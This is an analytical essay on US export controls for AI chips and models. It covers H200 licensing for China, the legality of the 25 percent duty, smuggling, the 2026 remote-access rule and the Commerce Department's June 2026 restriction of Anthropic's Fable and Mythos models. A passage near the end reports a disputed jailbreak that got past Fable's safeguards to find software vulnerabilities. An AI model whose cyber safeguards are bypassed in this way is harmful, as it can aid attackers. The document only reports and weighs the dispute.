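In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. The rule keeps the licence requirement but replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Dense speeds in the table are for 8-bit numbers.

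| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment of exports from the US to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the 2023 thresholds, but needs a licence since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |
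| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X's TPP is less than half a percent below the ceiling, and BIS names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, is more than twice as fast as the H200.

A chip below the ceilings must already be on sale in the United States. The seller must also certify or show that:

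- **Supply:** exports will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume:** the total TPP of the product exported to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from its first commercial sale to the date of the application.
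- **Users:** the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and no company on the Entity List is involved or will have remote access.
- **Customer checks:** the final recipient has procedures for screening remote users. The seller must give BIS a description of these procedures and of the site's physical security.
- **Disclosure:** BIS has a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, or with parent companies there.
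- **Testing:** an independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States will check every shipment there before export. It may test a sample from each batch.

BIS's introduction to the rule describes the volume cap as a share of units shipped, but the binding text uses total processing performance (TPP). Both methods give the same result for a single model with fixed specifications. The cap is generous for an older chip because it is based on all past sales in the United States. If Nvidia had already shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send 500,000 to China even if it never sold another in the United States.

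Several of the other conditions depend on promises by the Chinese recipient that American officials would find hard to check. The recipients may also have influenced the terms. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that Kessler sent him proposed security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026, and that he passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, which returned edits. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, in *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The conditions are meant to restrain the buyers, although consulting buyers about whether conditions are workable is common in commerce.

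The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS would still presume denial if Nvidia sent an H200 directly from Taiwan to China or sold one to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance on a possible loophole that may have let such subsidiaries obtain Blackwell chips. AsiaOne reports that Republican Representative Bill Huizenga objected to language allowing companies to keep chips they already had. Kessler answered that companies without the necessary licences should report themselves. BIS added a rule on remote access in November 2026. Some members of Congress want to ban certain chip sales by statute.

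Kessler also faced criticism over companies that BIS had not restricted. According to Democratic Representative Gregory Meeks, by July 2026 Commerce had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported that the department was holding back more than 100 proposed additions, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. ECRA gives Congress no direct way to force a listing.

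### How the government takes its share

Trump negotiated the government's share of H200 sales with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Huang told lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50 percent, Huang offered 15, and they settled on 25.

The earlier 15 percent share of H20 sales had no published legal basis. Nvidia said in 2025 that the government had issued no regulation requiring the payment, and it is unclear whether the government collected any money. News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) reports that Teter, Nvidia's lawyer, told the administration the company would not pay because he saw no legal basis for the demand. Cameron, however, says Nvidia and AMD agreed to the arrangement.

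The administration imposed the charge on the H200 as an import duty. On January 14, 2026, Trump issued a proclamation putting a 25 percent duty on a narrow group of advanced chips. He did so under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. BIS's rule, which took effect the next day, required those chips to be tested in the United States before going to China. An H200 worth $30,000 would therefore travel from a factory in Taiwan to the United States, incur a $7,500 duty on arrival, and be tested in a laboratory before leaving for China.

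The duty mostly doesn't apply to chips that stay in the country. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, consumer products and public agencies, and lets the Commerce Secretary exempt other uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the duty will apply to any chips for domestic use.

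### Is the charge lawful?

Vivian Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that both charges violate ECRA, infringe Congress's power over taxation, and may violate the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

ECRA prohibits any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Dong considers a share of the licensed sales to be such a fee. For the H200, the government's best answer is that customs officers collect the duty under a different statute, when the chip enters the United States. The Congressional Research Service adds that the duty could apply to some chips that never leave the United States, while a chip made in the United States and sold to China would not incur it. Dong replies that the government has only changed the place of payment, since a seller cannot use the easier licensing policy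 without importing the chips.

No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban. Its wording helps the government a little, because it refers to handling an application and not to everything a licensed seller must pay. But this defence is hard to use for the 15 percent charge, because Trump presented it as the price of the licences and cited no separate statute for it.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. An agency may charge for the cost of a service if Congress allows it, but a charge that raises general revenue is a tax. Dong points to Trump's own explanation of the H20 deal, that he wanted Nvidia "to pay us as a country something".

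The government can argue that Congress authorised the H200 duty through Section 232. The Supreme Court allowed a president to charge licence fees on imports under that section in 1976, and it again described the section as authorising duties in *Learning Resources*, its February 2026 decision on emergency tariffs. The same decision weakens any attempt to base the 15 percent charge on general powers to regulate exports. The court stressed that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026).

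The duty may not adjust imports, as Section 232 requires. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, but the duty does little to reduce that dependence because it exempts most chips for American users and falls on chips headed for China. The Congressional Research Service observes that the administration could be seen as adjusting imports in order to impose tariffs, the reverse of what Congress authorised. Supporters can reply that the duty gives Nvidia a reason to make its China-bound chips in the United States. Courts have traditionally deferred to presidents under Section 232, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision on how judges read statutes may reduce that deference.

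The Constitution's Export Clause states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." This is the most serious objection in one respect, because Congress could not fix the problem by passing a new law. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to charges on activities closely tied to exporting, such as insurance for export shipments.

The government had a reasonable defence for the H20, because Nvidia could ship it from Taiwan without it entering an American state. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the clause covers such sales. The administration gained an import to tax by sending H200s through the United States, but it lost much of that defence. It can still argue that the duty is not a tax on exports as such, because it applies on arrival and depends on how the importer will use the chip. Dong answers that the courts look at a tax's practical effect. The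 government also could not easily call the duty a testing fee, because it rises with the chip's value rather than the cost of the test.

The government's case is therefore strongest if judges treat the duty and the licence as separate measures. If they consider them together, the timing, the exemptions and Huang's account of the bargaining suggest that the 25 percent is the price of selling to China.

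Courts may never decide the question. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware for access to its records, but they did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. No direct challenge to the duty appears to have followed. The Congressional Research Service points out that chip companies have little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Dong believes that competitors, American chip customers and some state governments could sue instead. *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Congressman Meeks has accused the administration and Nvidia of violating constitutional limits on export fees.

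### Evidence on whether the controls worked

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 75 percent of the performance of the world's known AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Its data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners may be less open about their clusters. The figures also count chips by location, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

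Export controls probably explain part of this gap, but American companies also spent more on data centres and had a head start. The companies affected by the controls provide better evidence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Chinese manufacturers could not quickly fill the shortage. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 of them that year. The 2022 rule's thresholds nevertheless allowed exports of chips that DeepSeek used to build competitive models.

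The controls have also cost Nvidia sales in China. Huang told lawmakers that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. He has an interest in a high estimate, but lost sales on anything like that scale would give Chinese chipmakers money and customers they would otherwise have lacked.

#### Smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

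Prosecutions confirm that some of the schemes were large. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that a network had exported or tried to export. Trump said the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China. Prosecutors are also pursuing a case over servers linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. They say an executive helped finance and coordinate the shipments (International Business Times, *Smuggling of Nvidia Chips by Megaspeed Puts U.S. Export Controls Under New*, 2026).

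Congress is investigating whether Nvidia should have noticed more signs of chip smuggling. *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (ABC News, 2026) notes that sources told reporters the Justice Department had subpoenaed the company. Nvidia's general counsel, Teter, said he had ordered the company to stop selling to Megaspeed in October 2025. According to the House committee, he also said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of reports that smugglers, middlemen in third countries and remote access were undermining the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The claims about smuggling remain allegations, and they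 do not establish how many chips reached China.

#### Approved and delivered chips

Figures for legal sales are more precise, though approvals far exceed known deliveries. Commerce approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million, so Commerce approved roughly a quarter. Cameron reports that nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. Those H200s have more than eleven times the combined TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years.

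The approvals raise doubts about how strictly BIS applied its conditions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 licences. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Their listing does not prove that BIS broke the rule, because the Export Administration Regulations have a separate definition of military end user, and the department listed some buyers only after they had received approval.

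The released records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports of H200s had been "minimal". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, though the US had allowed each to buy up to 100,000. Together, those deliveries equalled about a seventh of the middle estimate for chips smuggled in 2024.

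Much of the remaining delay came from Beijing, which wanted companies to keep most H200s outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips. Chinese regulators suggested Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a company can satisfy both governments by keeping its chips there.

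## Can controls reach computing power rented from abroad?

Export law applies when someone sends an item abroad or transfers it within a foreign country. If a company in Shanghai rents time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips do not move and the company receives only the results of its computations. From 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated such rentals as a service outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In November 2026 it began to require licences for the chips used to provide them.

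### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to someone who has asked how the EAR apply to a particular activity. The question was about companies that let customers store data or run programs on the companies' computers. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. BSA (2023), a software industry group, quotes the reason: the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

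The customer could still break the law, for example by uploading controlled blueprints to a server in another country. The law firm memo *The export control implications of cloud computing* (Nixon Peabody, 2011) observes that BIS had put the burden of compliance on users of cloud services, not on providers.

In 2011 BIS said that the deemed export rule did not require a cloud provider to get a licence to employ a foreign network administrator in the United States who could see customers' files. It reasoned that the provider was not an exporter and so could not make a deemed export. Export Law Blog objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter, whether or not they export anything else. The objection is persuasive, since the rule exists to cover people who send nothing abroad.

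The third opinion (BIS, 2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to online stores whose customers use programs in the cloud. As Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains, BIS found no export of software as long as users do not download it, a finding that covers most of what companies now sell as "software as a service".

All three opinions predate the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 and interpret BIS's own regulations, which BIS can amend. But they left a large gap once AI chips came under control. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls did not stop data centres from offering remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would have required a licence. BIS was considering restrictions by late 2023, when BSA sent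 its comments.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the gap, the Remote Access Security Act. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced it in 2025. The bill would add remote access to the exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country that ECRA already covers, so BIS could require a licence for the rental itself. Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

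The bill has not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Opponents of BIS's new rule could cite the House vote as evidence that ECRA does not already cover rentals, since the bill would otherwise be unnecessary. But courts usually give little weight to bills that never became law, and BIS wrote the rule to avoid having to call a rental an export.

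### How section 744.24 works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence for advanced chips depending on how a data centre will use them. The new section 744.24 applies to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that more than 20 countries are under such an embargo.

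Suppose an operator in India orders H200s and plans to rent them to a Chinese AI developer. The seller needs a licence if it knows, at the time of the sale, that the data centre will provide this kind of access above a set threshold. Because the EAR defines knowledge broadly, the seller must look into the operator's customers and their owners. A customer registered in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and access through a middleman also counts.

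The chips remain controlled when they are built into a foreign-made server. Many foreign products with only a small share of American content fall outside the EAR, but Morrison Foerster points out that section 744.24 sets no minimum share.

The operator might instead buy the chips for Indian customers and take on the Chinese developer a year later. It would then need a licence itself, although the chips have not moved. BIS can require this because the EAR define a transfer within a country to include a change in how an item is used. The same duty applies to a later owner of the chips who had no part in the original sale. This is the closest the rule comes to regulating the rental, and a company could challenge it by arguing that a new customer for the same service is not a new use of the chip.

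BIS will review applications case by case, a more lenient policy than the one for selling the fastest chips to China. BIS could therefore let a data centre outside China rent Nvidia's B200 to a Chinese company that would not normally be allowed to buy the chip.

The rule appears not to cover chips inside the United States. When an American cloud company buys chips for a data centre in Virginia, nobody exports them, and the EAR's "in-country" transfers are those within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents those chips would therefore still be buying a service of the kind BIS described in 2009. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control that rental too.

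### How many chips the threshold allows

The licence requirement starts above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed that BIS also uses in its rules on chip sales. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has 36,000:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so the 758th H200 takes a data centre over the threshold.
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.33, so the 334th B200 does.

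With eight chips per server, that is about 95 H200 servers or 42 B200 servers. At $30,000 per chip, 758 H200s would cost about $23 million, a small sum for a commercial data centre.

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for its V3 model had a combined TPP about 2.7 times the threshold, so a developer with 757 H200s could in principle train the same model in roughly 2.7 times as long. The threshold therefore still allows a company to train models of that generation, but it would hold back one that wanted to rent the much larger clusters needed to compete with the leading developers.

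BIS counts "linked data centers" together toward the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading chips over several buildings. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

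A Chinese company might also rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data. But it would work well for running a finished model, since each site could serve users from its own copy.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption spares much ordinary business, but it will be difficult to police because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and a cloud provider may not be able to tell which its customer is doing.

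### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

Some data centres were already providing computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

This threat is weaker than the one behind the rest of the rule. A new sale or a change of use gives BIS a transaction to license, and anyone who goes ahead without a licence can be fined or prosecuted. An operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips may not have made a new transfer. BIS seems to be relying on the operator's need to buy more chips, which should persuade a growing cloud company but may matter less to one that does not plan to expand.

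### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. A Brazilian bank buying them for its own fraud detection now needs its supplier to get a licence. The exemption for buyers with American headquarters or parent companies depends on monthly reports to BIS, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

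The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that the United States may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status for the country in the export control system.

A third part of the rule concerns chip factories. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. These companies now have fewer ways to do so if the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence.

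BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months after abandoning it. Morrison Foerster writes that in the meantime companies were unsure whether parts of the rule that repeated older BIS guidance still applied.

The rescission ends the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and restores the earlier requirements for particular groups of countries. It also removes 4E091, the control list entry for model weights, which BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the rule that applies the EAR to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

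### Objections to the rule

**Past rentals.** In the rule, BIS makes several claims about the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but "contestable". Civil penalties do not require intent, so an operator could owe large fines for past rentals if BIS decided that they had needed a licence.

Operators can answer that they relied on BIS's own opinions, and Wiley Rein's account of the earlier law supports them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, defends the rule but also supports the operators' argument, perhaps unintentionally. He praised BIS for closing a loophole that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026), and a loophole is normally something the law allows.

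BIS has a better argument when a rental disguises a sale. It already required a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If an operator bought chips for a single Chinese customer that paid for and controlled them, BIS could argue that the customer was the real buyer. The 2009 opinion, which concerned the sale of computing capacity as a service, would not clearly protect such a deal.

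**Enforcement.** Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) asks whether more licence requirements will help if BIS cannot enforce the ones it has. The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, gives some reason for doubt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company.

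Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. They said Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, and that Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia's general counsel has dated the decision to stop selling to October 2025. Even on the government's account, Nvidia decided to stop at least five months after the investigation began.

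The new rule helps BIS somewhat by requiring sellers and data centres to investigate customers and their owners. Inspectors also have a fixed address to visit, which they lack when smugglers move chips from one warehouse to another. But counting the chips in a building does not reveal who is using them. To find that out, BIS will depend largely on records kept by operators who earn money from those customers.

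BIS did not publish evidence for each of the five countries, as Bureaucracy Times points out, so outsiders cannot tell why it chose Thailand and not one of Thailand's neighbours. The exemption adds to partner countries' grievance. A supplier must apply for a licence to sell chips to a Malaysian cloud company, but can sell the same chips to an American competitor in Malaysia without one.

The administration responds that the risk of diversion is higher than normal in all five countries. Megaspeed served Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, which makes the claim plausible for that region but doesn't explain why Brazil is included. The new rule is still less burdensome than the AI Diffusion Rule would have been, because that rule set caps for about 150 countries. Companies and foreign governments can send BIS comments until January 19, 2027, though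 the rule applies in the meantime.

### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, which lists two BIS officials as contacts for questions. But the bureau's press release said the rule was written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan's publication, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

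Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was completing the rule and might use it to answer its critics. The press release credited Treasury the same week that Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed over Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged their tension. According to ABC News, he suggested that Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

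The press release shows that the White House can have officials outside BIS draft an export rule, even though ECRA delegates authority over export controls to Commerce. Companies that want the threshold or the list of countries changed may therefore need to persuade Treasury and the National Security Council as well as BIS, which will read their comments. The press release was issued during a quarrel, however, so it is weak evidence of how BIS normally works.

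## Can the government treat access to an AI model as an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule in January 2025 about sending model weights abroad, but it has never published a rule that treats using a model over the internet as an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use two of its models.

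### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the US control list for the first time, under the code 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the licence requirement applied worldwide to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H200s running constantly at their full 8-bit speed would take about 58 days to do this. The rule did not cover closed-weight models below that threshold or any open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

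BIS also worried that a foreign company might train an advanced model in the United States and take the weights home. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes guidance that warned American cloud providers about this risk when they train a model for a foreign company's US subsidiary. The November 2026 rule on remote access appears not to cover chips in American data centres. It also abolished 4E091, so no entry on the control list now specifically covers the weights such a customer would take home, although the rules on military and intelligence users still apply.

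BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, but some commentaries date the end of 4E091 earlier. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025. That May, officials were only told not to enforce the rule, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports despite its headline.

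4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. The department could have started enforcing it, but that would have achieved little, because the entry covered transfers of weights and Anthropic was not sending its weights to customers.

#### Open weights

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally do not apply to "published" technology and software, which the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that BIS repeated this exclusion in 4E091, and that models such as Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen qualify for it automatically. BIS said in 2025 that the benefits of open weights "currently" outweighed the risks, so it may have intended to revisit the question.

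The exclusion has the odd result that a developer could have needed a licence under 4E091 to sell a powerful closed model to one carefully chosen foreign customer, but not to post an equally powerful model online for everyone, including foreign armies. The main practical argument for the exclusion is that a licence requirement cannot retrieve a file that thousands of people have already copied. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. For example, a government can restrict the chips needed to train a model, or a developer's private copy of the weights before publication.

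Export controls are even less useful against open models from other countries. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones. The article opposes a ban on open models but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a duty would be a safety law and would not depend on anything leaving the United States.

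### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on June 12, 2026. The letter covered Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had just released to the public, and the related Mythos 5. It applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those who worked for Anthropic. US citizens and permanent residents could still use the models.

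Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone late that evening because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Its other models stayed online.

The next day, the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that customers in any country could run it on their own hardware. Lawfare calls this the market's reply, though Z.ai can hardly have prepared the release overnight. The release did show that foreign customers who had lost access to Fable could turn to models that the Commerce Department could not switch off.

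On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the department's evidence and legal authority. They also asked what would persuade it to restore access and who would decide.

Lutnick partly relaxed the controls in a second letter on June 26. He exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the letter offered no exemption for Fable 5, the model most customers had been using. Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

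The department withdrew the controls on June 30, according to HSF Kramer, but S&P Global calls this a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

### Two accounts of the risk

The government and Anthropic agree that someone found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, but disagree about how much it mattered.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. As Rozenshtein recounts it, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed officials that it could bypass Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and called the export control a reluctant last resort. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said the controls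 followed within two hours of Anthropic's refusal (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

Anthropic gave its version on the evening of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only orally. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak.

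Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. It had tried to ensure that any successful method would either be narrow or take a lot of resources to find, and it kept customer data for 30 days to detect misuse. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked across a wide range of cyberattacks. Anthropic said that if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

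These accounts could both be partly right. A jailbreak that reveals minor flaws in one demonstration might reveal serious ones in other software. Defenders find flaws every day, but finding them is also useful to attackers. However, if GPT-5.5 could do the same work, cutting off Fable alone would have protected very little. The House members asked Commerce whether it had tested all models against the same standard, and an outsider would most need to see that comparison.

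Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, assesses models. The public has no technical report to check either account against.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. Hegseth's remark lends this some support, but officials could dislike Anthropic and still have a real concern about the jailbreak.

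### The legal argument

Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) concerns interim controls on emerging technologies. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach certain foreign military intelligence services. To justify a ban on all foreign users, the government has to defend the following claims:

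- Fable and Mythos are "technology" in the sense of export law.
- Anthropic "releases" that technology when a model answers a foreign person's question.
- Commerce may impose interim controls on a technology that agencies have not yet formally identified as emerging, or a rule about military intelligence can support a ban on every foreign person.

Commerce needs the claims about technology and release to hold under either provision, at least for foreign users inside the United States. It needs to win on only one of the two provisions, interim controls or military intelligence.

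#### Is a model "technology"?

ECRA defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, a program or another technology. The usual example is a blueprint. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word to 1996 or earlier, long before anyone sold access to a language model.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might want to control: a model's weights, its answers, and any use of the running model.

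Weights fit the definition most easily, because a person who has them has the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that the company might need some of those employees to repair the safeguards.

A model's answers could also count as exports. Instructions for building hacking software that already needs an export licence may be controlled technology even if a model wrote them. According to an article in Just Security, leading models can probably produce such controlled information. The article also argues that the regulations are badly suited to a system that writes new material for anonymous users, because they were designed for single transfers of fixed information between known parties.

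This theory has the advantage that a user plainly receives the answer. However, it would justify blocking only dangerous answers, and most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole, without mentioning particular answers or naming any controlled product they might help someone build. Rozenshtein observes that to defend this requirement with the theory about answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to stop the dangerous ones, which makes the legal question depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

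#### Is an answer a "release"?

To control access by foreign users inside the United States, the government has to rely on the deemed export rule, which applies only if someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a chatbot is hard to fit into this rule. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology to the foreign person, so a brief look at an item may not count, and the mere possibility of access does not. Someone who asks Fable a question sees its reply but learns nothing directly about the model's weights or design.

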